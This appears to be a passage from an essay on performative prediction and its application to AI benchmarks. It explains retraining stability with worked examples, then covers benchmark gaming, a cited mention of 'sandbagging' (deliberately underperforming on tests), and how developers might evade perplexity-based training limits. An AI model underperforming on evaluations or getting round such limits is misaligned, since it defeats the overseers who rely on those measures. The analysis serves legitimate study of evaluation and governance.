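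Mofakhami and colleagues tested this on the same credit data with a small network. A rejected applicant reapplied with the changeable features of another randomly chosen applicant. The chance of rejection was the predicted risk plus a constant δ, and the predictions ran from 0 to 1 − δ. The guarantee for networks holds if δ is above 0.67. Retraining settled when δ was 0.7 and when it was 0.9, as they expected.

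This guarantee holds only when the model has a weak influence on the population. At δ = 0.7 the bank turns down at least 70 per cent of applicants whatever the model predicts, so the choice of model affects at most the remaining 30 per cent. The stricter measure also rules out reactions that produce new kinds of cases. It therefore excludes the applicants in the earlier simulation, who shift their features to new values, and anyone who invents a new way of gaming.

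### Using older data

The theorem gives an upper limit on how long retraining takes to settle, and this limit cannot be improved in general when each retraining uses only the latest data. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* by constructing cases in which the distance shrinks no faster than (εβ/γ)^t.

Training on older data as well as the latest can help retraining settle. Suppose the loss is the squared error and the outcome is always 1 − θ, as with Palacio-Vera's contrarian drivers. Ordinary retraining alternates between 0 and 1. A forecaster who fits each model to the average of the last two rounds gets 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625, 0.56 and approaches 0.5. Averaging dampens swings in the same way as correcting only part of the last error. If the outcome is 1 + 1.1θ, however, the predictions grow without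 limit, and averaging two rounds only slows the growth.

Khorsandi and colleagues proved that, in the setting of Mofakhami and colleagues, averaging two rounds lets retraining settle under a somewhat stronger reaction, raising the limit on the factor from 1 to about 1.155. They also found that, in the original setting, no way of weighting past rounds can guarantee a factor below half of εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.8, ordinary retraining may need 31 rounds to cut the distance to the stable model to a thousandth of its initial value, and even the best mixture may need about 8. In a credit simulation, using two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the disturbance that each new model caused in the early rounds, while longer histories added less and less.

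### Strong reactions

All these guarantees need a fairly weak reaction. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can also settle under a strong reaction, provided that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. His example is a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose that

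watch time = quality + b × prediction.

If b = 3, ordinary retraining diverges, because each new prediction is three times the last one plus the quality. Hardt adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the loss, which makes each new prediction equal to (quality + b × old prediction)/(1 + δ). Retraining then settles whenever b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ.

With b = 3 and δ = 6, the prediction for a video of quality 10 settles at 10/(7 − 3) = 2.5 minutes, and the prediction for a video of quality 20 settles at 5. Visitors watch for 17.5 and 35 minutes. The predictions are far too low, but they are proportional to quality, so they rank the videos correctly. The platform can also recover the true qualities. Starting from 0, the first video's predictions go to 1.43 and then 2.04. The second step is 3/7 of the first, and multiplying by 1 + δ = 7 gives b = 3. The first video's quality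 is then 2.5 × (7 − 3) = 10.

The ranking can fail if b differs between videos, a case Hardt's formulas also cover. Suppose prominence gives a video of quality 10 a strong boost, with b = 5, and a video of quality 20 a weak one, with b = 1. Their predictions settle at 10/(7 − 5) = 5 and 20/(7 − 1) = 3.3, so the worse video ranks first. A ranking can fail in the same way when some of those being ranked are better than others at gaming the measure.

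Hardt's result applies to reactions of this additive form. For reactions in general, finding a stable point is hard when the effect is strong. Farina and Perdomo report a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and others that the problem is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ is clearly above 1. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this by letting the forecaster draw a model at random from a collection of past models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have done better, on average, on the data that the mixture brings about. They prove that a forecaster can build one for any reaction map, even one with jumps, by using a learning method with vanishing regret. Regret is the method's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight, and it vanishes if the average per round shrinks to zero. For squared error,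 the mixture's distance from perfect stability is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rounds.

Refitting to all the data so far, instead of only the latest, is such a method when the loss is the squared error. In the example that cycled 1, 0, 1, 0, a forecaster who does this and starts at 0 goes 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and settles near ½. The mixture is almost stable, but its equilibrium is uninformative, like that of the coin-tossing forecaster in the opening section, because forecasts that are always near ½ don't help predict which outcome will follow. The guarantee is so general because it requires only that no fixed model would have done better on the same data, and here every fixed model does badly.

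### The missing reaction maps

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys what researchers have proved since 2020. The convergence theorem has held up and now has many variants. Under similar conditions, retraining still settles if the company updates its model after every new case, or if people adapt gradually and their behaviour depends on earlier models too. For losses that are smooth but not convex, researchers can guarantee only approximate stability. The 2020 paper also proves that any stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of any performative optimum, where L is the most that the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. This limit is loose in the coin example, where the actual gap is only 0.083.

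Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a reaction map in the real world. To record one, a bank would have to deploy many models, wait for applicants to adjust to each, and then wait again to see who defaults, which would be slow, expensive and possibly unethical. Most experiments instead add an invented reaction to a real data set, as the credit simulations do. These experiments can confirm that the mathematics works and that its conditions are conservative, but they can't show whether ε in any real market is 0.01 or 100.

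The basic theory also assumes that people finish reacting before the next refit. Traffic may adjust to a navigation app within hours, but loan applicants may need years to learn what a new model rewards. A bank that refits every year would then be fitting each model to applicants who are still adjusting to several earlier ones.

Most of the theory concerns a single institution. If several institutions draw on the same population, each one's data depend on all of their models. Retraining then settles under some conditions, but Georgios Piliouras and Fang-Yi Yu found that it can also become chaotic.

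## Why a stable point can still be a bad one

A company whose retraining has reached a stable point can't tell from its data how well another model would perform once people reacted to it. A stable point may be almost as good as the best model, or it may be the worst model available, depending largely on how strongly people react.

### How far a stable point can be from the optimum

Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable point and a performative optimum are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L measures how sharply the loss changes with the data. To see why, suppose a company moves from its stable point to a model a distance d away.

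1. If the data stayed the same, the loss would rise by at least γd²/2, because the stable model sits at the bottom of a bowl with that curvature.
2. The data actually move by at most εd, which can lower the loss by at most Lεd.
3. The new model can be as good as the old one only if Lεd is at least γd²/2, which means that d is at most 2Lε/γ.

The same two amounts limit what the company could gain. The difference Lεd − γd²/2 is at most L²ε²/2γ, so if people react half as strongly, the largest possible gain falls to a quarter. In the coin example, with ε = 0.2, L = 1 and γ = 2, the optimum lies within 0.2 of the stable point, and moving there lowers the error by at most 0.01. The actual distance is 0.083 and the actual reduction is 0.004. If ε were 0.02, the gain would be at most 0.0001, which would rarely justify looking for the optimum.

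This reassurance depends on L as well as ε. When models or data range widely, L can be large, and the limit may then be larger than the distance between any two models the company could choose.

### A stable point that is the worst choice

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem with a well-behaved loss in which the only stable point is the worst model. A video platform can illustrate this abstract problem. The platform chooses how heavily to promote one kind of video, θ, on a scale from 0 to 10. Viewers' appetite for these videos, z, grows with exposure and equals εθ. The platform earns θz − θ²/2, because promotion brings in more money when appetite is high but costs more as θ rises. The loss is minus this profit, and γ and β are both 1.

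With ε = 0.8, the outcomes are:

| Promotion (θ) | Appetite it produces | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 30 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 19.2 |
| 6.4 | 5.1 | 12.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any fixed appetite z, the most profitable promotion level is θ = z. A platform that starts at 10 observes an appetite of 8 and calculates that cutting promotion to 8 would raise its profit from 30 to 32. After the cut, the appetite drops to 6.4 and the profit falls to 19.2. In each later round, the platform again expects its profit to rise, but it falls. Retraining converges to a promotion level of 0, where nobody wants the videos and the platform has no reason to promote them, even though every other level would earn more.

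In this problem the loss after people react is (γ/2 − εβ)θ², so the result depends on ε:

- If ε is below γ/2β, here 0.5, the stable point 0 is also the best choice.
- If ε is between γ/2β and γ/β, here between 0.5 and 1, retraining still converges to 0, but 0 is now the worst choice.
- If ε is above γ/β, retraining moves away from 0. With ε = 1.2, a platform that starts at 1 goes to 1.2, 1.44 and eventually 10, where the range ends. That is the best choice, with a profit of 70.

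For some values of ε that meet the condition for retraining to settle, ε < γ/β, settling is therefore the worst possible outcome. Perdomo and colleagues' bound on the distance between the stable point and the optimum doesn't rule this out, because with L = 10 and ε = 0.8 the bound is 16 and the scale is only 10 long. If the scale ran to 100, the platform would forgo a profit of 3,000 instead of 30. Miller and colleagues proved that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large.

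Retraining can also move away from a good stable point. If the loss is the squared error and the outcome is always 1 + 3θ, a forecast of −0.5 is both stable and optimal, but retraining from 0 never reaches it. Miller and colleagues showed that when the data shift in proportion to the model, as they do here, the performative risk can be convex however strong the reaction is. The forecaster can then find the minimum by experiment. The error is 1 at a forecast of 0, 1.44 at 0.1 and 0.64 at −0.1, so the forecaster learns to try lower forecasts.

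A quicker method is to estimate how outcomes react to forecasts and then calculate the optimum. Forecasts of 0 and 1 produce outcomes of 1 and 4, which are enough to work out the rule 1 + 3θ and the optimal forecast, −0.5. Miller and colleagues proved that this method needs much less data than searching by experiment, if the reaction has the assumed form.

Without such an assumption, the search has to cover all models, but a company doesn't have to deploy every one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that rules some out in advance. Suppose Lε is 1 and the current model has a loss of 5. Another model, at a distance of 2 from the current one, would have a loss of 10 on the current data. Deploying it would change the data, but that could lower its loss by at most 2, to 8, so the company can discard it without trying it. The method needs an upper limit on ε, and companies seldom know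 one.

### A low error can come from harming people

A company that finds the performative optimum may have found a way to make people predictable. Suppose a lender accepts every applicant but charges higher interest rates to those it predicts are riskier, and higher rates push more borrowers into default. If the lender predicts that a group's chance of default is p, the actual chance is 0.2 + 0.75p.

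| Predicted chance of default | Actual chance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 80% (stable point) | 80% | 0.16 |
| 100% (performative optimum) | 95% | 0.05 |

Of the three predictions, the one that ruins almost every borrower has the lowest error, and the one that harms them least has the highest. Retraining leads to the middle row, where the predictions are exactly right and four in five borrowers default. Someone who checked the lender's predictions against its records would find nothing wrong with the stable model and would rate the optimum even better.

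A stable point can be bad because the loss function counts only the gap between prediction and outcome. If the lender added the default rate to the squared error, the totals for the three predictions would be 0.40, 0.96 and 1.00, and predicting 0 would be best. The theory accepts any loss function, so it can describe a lender that cares about its borrowers, but only if someone chooses a loss function that includes their welfare.

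A model that makes no errors can also harm people if they have to game it. Suppose that applicants with a true score of 60 or more repay their loans, and that everyone can inflate their score by up to 10 points to get one. A cut-off of 60 lets in applicants whose true score is as low as 50. A cut-off of 70 admits exactly the right people, but those with a true score between 60 and 70 have to inflate it to get a loan they deserved anyway. Researchers call this harm to qualified people the social burden. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a finding by Meena Jagadeesan and others that, among the optima for a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, the one calculated for perfectly rational applicants imposes the highest social burden.

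Steering can benefit both sides. For example, a reader can steer developers away from gaming a manipulable score by giving it less weight than the data justify. But prediction error doesn't measure whether steering helped or hurt people, so judging that requires separate evidence about what happened to them.

### When people remember earlier models

The basic theory assumes that the reaction map never changes, so deploying the same model twice produces the same population. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the population depend on its own previous state as well as on the current model. An equilibrium is then a population and a model such that the population stays the same as long as the model is in use, and the model is the best fit to that population.

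In one of their examples, each outcome is 1 + ε × (last outcome) + ε × (forecast), and the forecaster retrains by forecasting the last outcome. If ε is 0.6 and people have no memory of the last outcome, the outcome is 1 + 0.6 × forecast and retraining settles at 2.5. With memory, each outcome is 1 plus 1.2 times the last one, so the outcomes go 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and grow without limit. The example allows only forecasts of 1 or more, and none of them is an equilibrium. If ε is 0.4, retraining with memory settles at an equilibrium of 5.

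Brown and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable pair if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, which in this example means ε < 0.5. This condition is stricter than the one for people without memory, ε < γ/β, because reactions add up. With ε = 0.6, if a forecaster raises the forecast by 1 and holds it there, the outcome rises by 0.6, then by another 0.36, then by 0.216, approaching a total of 1.5. In general the total is ε/(1 − ε), and substituting it for ε in the condition for people without memory gives the condition of Brown and colleagues. The same substitution raises the upper bound on the distance between the stable point and the optimum to 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)). Here the optimum is the model with the lowest loss after people have finished reacting to it.

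An equilibrium can still exist when people's reactions depend on earlier releases. But a company that measures those reactions shortly after a release will underestimate them, and may wrongly conclude that retraining is safe.

Delayed reactions do less damage than accumulating ones. Brown and colleagues also studied a population in which some groups hear about a new model later than others. If retraining would settle with immediate reactions, it also settles with these delays, but more slowly. In a simulation on the same credit data as before, with three groups that reacted up to two rounds late, accuracy rose to a high level long before the model stopped changing, except when gaming was very easy. At a medium strength of reaction, the group that heard first got 2.37 per cent more favourable predictions over the first ten rounds than the group that heard last. Waiting to retrain until all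 the groups had caught up reduced this gap only to 2.09 per cent.

Retraining can even converge to an equilibrium when people react slowly but move away from it when they react quickly. If the outcome is 1 − 1.5 × forecast, retraining from a forecast of 0 gives outcomes of 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.63, with ever wider swings. If only half the population updates its behaviour in each round, the outcomes are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.406, and they approach 0.4, the forecast that equals its own outcome.

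Populations also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) describes the data as a mixture of a part that reacts to the model and a part that drifts on its own. If the two parts are equally large, and the outcome is 1 + 1.2θ in the reacting part and stays at 0 in the other, where θ is the current forecast, each retraining gives a new forecast of 0.5 + 0.6θ. The forecast settles at 1.25, although it would diverge if everyone reacted.

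But if the other part's outcome rises by 1 in every round, there is no resting point. The forecasts end up rising by 1.25 a round and staying 1.25 too low.

### Several predictors at once

Banks, navigation apps and hedge funds often make predictions about the same people or prices, so each company's data depend on every company's model. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, distinguish two kinds of equilibrium. At a performatively stable equilibrium, each company's model is the best fit to the data it sees. At a Nash equilibrium, each company also accounts for how its own model changes its data, and none would gain by changing its model alone. Retraining finds a performatively stable equilibrium under mild conditions, but a Nash equilibrium is harder to find.

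Competition tends to bring the stable and optimal points together. In the coin example, a single forecaster minimizes the error at θ = 0.333, by exaggerating well beyond the stable value of 0.25. If four equally influential forecasters share that forecaster's influence, the Nash equilibrium is at 0.267, because each one can influence the coin only a little. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this influence called performative power, the largest average change in people's data that a company could cause by changing its algorithm. In a simple model of competing platforms, a monopoly has the most power, and two platforms with interchangeable services have none.

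But competition makes it harder for retraining to settle. Each company has a factor εβ/γ that measures how strongly its data respond to everyone's models. As Farina and Perdomo summarize it, the condition of Narang and colleagues is that the squares of these factors must add up to less than 1. With a factor of 0.4 each, six companies meet the condition and seven don't.

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied a model in which this problem is especially clear, because the equilibrium always exists. Several forecasters predict the same outcome, and their forecasts push it in the opposite direction. The only stable point also has the lowest total loss. The forecasters adjust their models step by step, and they reach the stable point if the steps are small enough relative to their combined influence.

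In a simplified version, adding forecasters can keep the forecasts from settling. Let the outcome be 10 minus 0.4 times the sum of all forecasts, and let each forecaster correct a quarter of its last error. Seventeen forecasters settle, but with eighteen, the corrections overshoot by more each time. A forecast of 10/(1 + 0.4 × 18) = 1.22 would still come true if all eighteen made it, but the forecasters move away from it. In the model of Piliouras and Yu, which keeps the forecasts within limits, the result can be chaos in the mathematical sense. Two groups of forecasters that start almost identically can keep drifting apart and coming close again forever. For any step size, some settings become chaotic once there are enough forecasters.

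Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for mixtures of past models holds for any number of companies. If every company uses a learning method with vanishing regret, the record of all their models is stable on average. Farina and Perdomo proved a similar result for people who remember. In both cases the models may keep changing, and the average loss may be far from the lowest possible.

### The price of performativity

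Even when a good equilibrium exists, a company has to estimate it from limited data, and feedback makes this harder. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) calculated how much harder in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*. Conformal prediction turns a forecast into a range with a guaranteed hit rate, called its coverage. For 90 per cent coverage, a forecaster tests the model on cases it did not train on and finds the distance within which 90 per cent of the errors lie. If that distance is 12, the forecaster publishes every forecast as plus or minus 12. For yes-or-no questions, the range is a set of answers. A set that contains both "will repay" and "will default" is always right but gives the lender no information.

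The coverage guarantee for prediction ranges holds only if new cases come from the same population as the test cases, so old test cases no longer justify it once the model changes the population. Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore ask for ranges that have the promised coverage at the stable point.

Their measure of feedback, here called κ, is the most that the probability of any event can change when the model moves by one unit. In their lending example, a bank lends to applicants above a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that moving the cut-off by 0.01 changes the decision for at most 3 per cent of applicants, and that getting a loan changes someone's chance of default by 20 percentage points. Then the probability of any event changes by at most 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006, and dividing by 0.01 gives a κ of 0.6.

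When κ is below 1, the promised coverage is achievable, but the amount of data needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − κ)². Mahrous and Di Pietro call this factor the price of performativity. It is 4 for κ = 0.5, about 11 for κ = 0.7 and 100 for κ = 0.9.

Estimating a stable point takes more data because feedback magnifies small differences. Suppose the chance of default is 0.04 + 0.9θ in one town and 0.05 + 0.9θ in another, where θ is the predicted chance. For any given prediction, the towns differ by one percentage point, but their stable points are 0.04/0.1 = 40 per cent and 0.05/0.1 = 50 per cent. To know the stable point to within ten points, the lender has to measure the chance of default at a given prediction to within one point, which takes a hundred times as much data as measuring it to within ten.

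Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that when κ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the promised coverage and informative ranges in every environment, however much data it collects. Their proof compares two environments. In one, the event is slightly more likely than the forecast, say by 0.1 of a percentage point, and in the other it is slightly less likely. The first has its stable point at 99.9 per cent and the second at 0.1 per cent, so the only informative 90 per cent set is "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. At a forecast of 50 per cent, though, the event happens 50.1 per cent of the time in the first and 49.9 per cent in the second. With a large enough sample, the forecaster could tell these two apart, but for any sample size, some pair of environments is too close to distinguish.

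This result describes the worst case. A forecaster who knows more about how people react, such as which of the two directions they push in, may still be able to give useful ranges when κ is above 1. For forecasters without that knowledge, Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend weakening the feedback, since more data won't help.

Their simulations fit the predicted growth in sample size reasonably well. Bringing coverage within two percentage points of the target took about 107/(1 − κ)² + 97 cases, which is about 200 without feedback and 1,290 at κ = 0.7. The increase is about sixfold rather than elevenfold because the constant 97 cases don't depend on feedback. In a test on credit data with simulated gaming, the coverage of ranges based on old data fell well below 90 per cent as gaming became easier. Retraining and then testing on fresh data kept coverage close to 90 per cent, but the ranges were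 much wider.

Such a guarantee doesn't show that the stable point is a good one. For the lender who charges risky borrowers more, κ is 0.75, so a valid guarantee requires about sixteen times as much data. With a target of 80 per cent coverage, the lender could then publish "will default" for every borrower and be right as often as promised. If the lender had predicted no risk, the default rate would have stayed at 20 per cent.

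## Applying the models to AI benchmarks

Lucas had tax credits and inflation in mind, Strathern degree classes, and Perdomo and colleagues credit scores. To apply their results to AI benchmarks, we have to decide what stands for each quantity. For performative prediction, one correspondence is:

| Performative prediction | AI benchmark |
|---|---|
| The published model, θ | The tasks and the scoring rule |
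| The people who react | Developers |
| One case, z = (x, y) | One AI model, where x is its answers to the tasks and y its deployment value |
| The reaction map, D(θ) | The AI models that exist once developers have responded |
| The loss | The mismatch between score and deployment value |
| Retraining | Issuing a new version |
| A stable point | A version the evaluator would choose again after seeing the AI models built under it |
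| The performative optimum | The version with the smallest mismatch once developers have responded |

In the credit example, the model is the bank's formula, and the applicants react to it. For AI, the benchmark takes the place of the formula and the AI models take the place of the applicants, so the word "model" now refers to what is being scored.

In Lucas's terms, the policy rule, λ, is the way buyers, investors and regulators act on scores, and when it changes, the relation between score and deployment value shifts. Suppose that when only researchers looked at a programming benchmark, each extra 10 points went with 8 more customer requests completed out of 100. A company concludes that a model scoring 80 will complete 16 more requests per 100 than one scoring 60, and pays extra for it. But many companies now buy by score, so developers concentrate their training on the kind of task in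 the benchmark, and 10 points go with only 3 more requests. The company gets 6 more completed requests per 100 instead of 16, although the evaluator hasn't changed the tasks.

The evaluator chooses θ but has little control over λ. A benchmark can therefore become less useful simply because people have begun to use its scores to make funding and purchasing decisions.

### When nobody refits the benchmark

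Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem is about repeated cycles of publishing, observing and refitting. An evaluator who keeps the same tasks never refits, so the condition ε < γ/β does not apply. The reaction map still applies, because developers respond to the tasks they are given.

Developers respond to a benchmark repeatedly, building each model on what they learned from the last. The population of models therefore depends on its own past, as in Brown and colleagues' version of performative prediction. Suppose the first release after publication inflates scores by 6 points, and each later release adds 0.6 times as much as the one before. Total inflation is then 6 points after the first release, 9.6 after the second and 11.8 after the third, and it approaches 15. An evaluator who checks only the first release will see less than half of the eventual effect.

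Buyers refit even when the benchmark is static. If models with high scores disappoint them, they put less weight on the score next time. The results about readers who adjust their weight on a gamed score therefore carry over to a static benchmark. The buyers' weight on the score settles when the stakes are moderate and swings back and forth when they are high. This applies only to buyers who find out how well the models do the work they bought them for.

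Even a new version of a benchmark is seldom a refit in the theorem's sense. A lender eventually learns who repaid and can refit its model to those outcomes, but an evaluator usually sees only scores, not deployment value. So evaluators tend to choose new tasks by difficulty. If every model solves the same 600 of 1,000 tasks, replacing those 600 with harder puzzles will spread the scores out again. But if customers never need such puzzles solved, the mismatch between scores and deployment value may be as large as before. A version can therefore be stable, in the sense that the evaluator sees no reason to change it, even if its scores are a poor guide to deployment value.

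Lucas's argument assumes only a settled rule and people who know it, not repeated publication, so his prediction that behaviour will change and then settle also applies to a static benchmark.

### A handful of competing developers

In the credit example, no single applicant matters to the bank's data. Only a few developers build the leading AI models, so one company's decision can change the population. Suppose there are five developers, and each starts training specifically for a benchmark's mathematics problems once these count for more than a certain share of the total score. The thresholds are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent. If the evaluator raises the share from 19 to 21 per cent, the proportion of developers who train specifically for these problems jumps from 20 to 40 per cent. With 5,000 developers spread over the same range, the same change would move the proportion by only about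 5 points, in many tiny steps.

A reaction map with jumps has no finite ε, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover it. Farina and Perdomo's result for random mixtures of past models allows jumps, but its guarantee is only useful after many rounds, and a benchmark with three versions in its lifetime has too few.

Another problem is that competition between developers can lead to more than one outcome for the same benchmark. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast economic forecasts, where everyone reacts to one number for the whole economy, with machine learning, where each person reacts to an individual prediction. A leaderboard combines the two, since developers react to their own scores and to their rivals'.

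Suppose two developers with equally good models split sales worth 10 evenly. Gaming the benchmark costs 3. A developer that games it alone takes all the sales but loses 4 in reputation, because its score looks suspicious beside its rival's. If both game it, neither score looks suspicious and they split the sales evenly again.

- If neither games, each earns 5. A developer that started gaming would earn 10 − 3 − 4 = 3, so neither starts.
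- If both game, each earns 5 − 3 = 2. A developer that stopped would lose all its sales and earn 0, so neither stops.

Both situations are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on the industry's history. D(θ) isn't well defined in this case because it assigns only one population to each benchmark. The relation between score and deployment value still depends on the rule, as Lucas claimed, but it can no longer be worked out from the rule alone.

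### Capability growth and new training methods

AI models also improve for reasons unrelated to any particular benchmark, such as more computing power and better algorithms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that performative prediction leaves out such causes by design.

If a benchmark's average score rises by 20 points in a year and would have risen by 14 had nobody published the benchmark, the reaction map accounts for only 6 of those points. The rise behind the other 14 will continue, so there is no resting point, as in Lee and Zrnic's model of a population that partly drifts on its own. Even if nobody games the benchmark, every model will eventually solve nearly all of a fixed set of tasks.

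The results about rankings hold up better. In the toy model of gaming, the correlation between score and quality depends on the stakes and on how much gaming ability varies, not on average quality. If every model improves by 14 points, the ranking stays as informative as before, until scores approach the maximum.

The reaction map also changes as developers learn new ways to respond, although the basic theory holds it fixed. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, lets developers train directly on almost any kind of task that a computer can mark. This method has therefore made automatically marked benchmarks more exposed to targeted training.

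In the earlier example where the outcome is 1 plus ε times the forecast, the stable forecast rises from 2 to 10 as ε goes from 0.5 to 0.9, and once ε reaches 1, retraining no longer settles. So even if an evaluator's past updates have always settled, the next one may not if developers have since become better at responding.

Lucas's remedy is hard to apply to AI benchmarks. The structural relations he hoped to find depend partly on technology, which changes quickly in AI. This strengthens his warning against relying on past relations, but economists' method for replacing them would have to predict new training techniques.

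### Performative power

An evaluator who wants to know how much any of this matters needs a measure of the benchmark's influence. One candidate is performative power, which the previous section mentioned in connection with competing platforms. Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner defined it in 2022 as

P = the maximum over f of (1/n) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where the sum runs over the n participants u. Here z(u) is a participant's data under the firm's current algorithm, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm used algorithm f instead, and dist measures how far apart they are. The maximum covers all the algorithms that the firm could choose.

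For a benchmark, let the participants be developers' models and f be another version the evaluator could publish. Suppose the most influential change would be to add a section of medical questions, which would raise five models' scores on such questions by 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0 points. The evaluator's performative power over scores is the average, 10. If the same change would make the models 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points more useful to doctors, the evaluator's power over deployment value is only 2. The score gains include those from gaming and from skills too narrow to help anyone, so high performative power over scores doesn't mean that the evaluator is improving AI models.

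A leading benchmark probably has a lot of power over scores, but nobody knows how much it has over deployment value. Measuring either requires an estimate of what developers would have built under a different benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 critical publications, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. A benchmark can therefore influence spending, but customers gained nothing if the money went into running the model for longer during the test.

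Power also depends on the alternatives. A developer that does badly on one benchmark can advertise its result on another, much as users can leave one platform for a competitor. A benchmark that regulators adopt is harder to avoid. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to be fundamental to deciding which general-purpose AI models pose a "systemic risk" under the European Union's AI Act. That classification brings extra obligations, so a developer may want a low score. Their review also covers research on "sandbagging", in which a developer programs a model to underperform on a test.

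### Benchmarks that change what counts as good

The term "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, someone who says "I apologize" is performing an action rather than describing one. Researchers studying finance later used the word for theories of markets that change the markets. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Grill for the view that benchmarks are performative in this broader sense. On this view, benchmarks help to shape AI development and have political, economic and cultural effects, rather than passively measuring how things are.

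In performative prediction, people's features and outcomes react to what is published, but the standard for a good outcome stays the same. A benchmark can also change that standard by changing what people want from AI.

Suppose that customers value programming and customer support equally, and a leading benchmark tests only programming. A model that scores 90 for programming and 40 for support has a deployment value of 65, which is 25 below its benchmark score. If businesses then reorganize their work around what AI does well, programming may come to count for 80 per cent of what they want. The model's deployment value would then be 80, and the mismatch would shrink from 25 points to 10. The benchmark would become more accurate without any change in the model. A customer who still needs support as much as programming would get the same model as before, but fewer other companies would be asking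 for better support.

An evaluator who looked only at the mismatch would count this as an improvement. It is one if customers are happier with the new use of AI, but not if they merely gave up on the old one, and the evaluator can't tell which from scores.

The sociological accounts don't estimate how large such effects are. The review is also weak evidence of how common they are, because Eriksson and colleagues set out to collect papers that criticize benchmarks. The review does cite a finding by Koch and others that more than 70 per cent of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. So the data available may influence what researchers treat as a test of ability.

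### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In late 2026, before anyone had adopted perplexity as a limit, two AI companies argued in public about how developers would react to the measure. Perplexity comes from pretraining, the first of two stages of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, or token, across a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is the average of ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the pretrained model assigned to the token that came next. A lower score is better, and a model that assigns every correct token a probability of one half scores about 0.69.

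Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores in November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that progress in predicting text underlies most other progress in AI, and that perplexity could therefore be a shared measure for safety standards. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposes that developers agree not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

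That range may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The company's best unreleased model in November scored 0.732. At the recent pace, the score would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, backed limits of this kind in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Four days later Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of its competitor Anthropic, published Anthropic's scores and a reply. He called loss an excellent research tool but, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), named three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

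Pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the reply, gives figures for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's index is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
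| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. This objection would hold even if no developer reacted to the limit. Pachocki anticipated it, since he names advances outside pretraining as one of four challenges, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026).

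### How developers would get round a limit

Developers normally game a measure to look better, but under a limit based on pretraining loss, they would want their models to look worse at predicting text. Kaplan argues that they would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't buy pretraining loss. According to 机器之心, he gives two examples of changes that wouldn't weaken the finished product: a developer could alter how training winds down, or train partly for some other objective. Making a model look worse on a broad capability index is harder, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie about it.

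Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to some text that occurs, yet it could be highly capable. They think auditors would catch a trick this crude, but that it may be unclear whether subtler changes count as gaming.

For example, the choice of tokens affects perplexity per token. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625. Dividing by the length of the original text instead would solve this problem.

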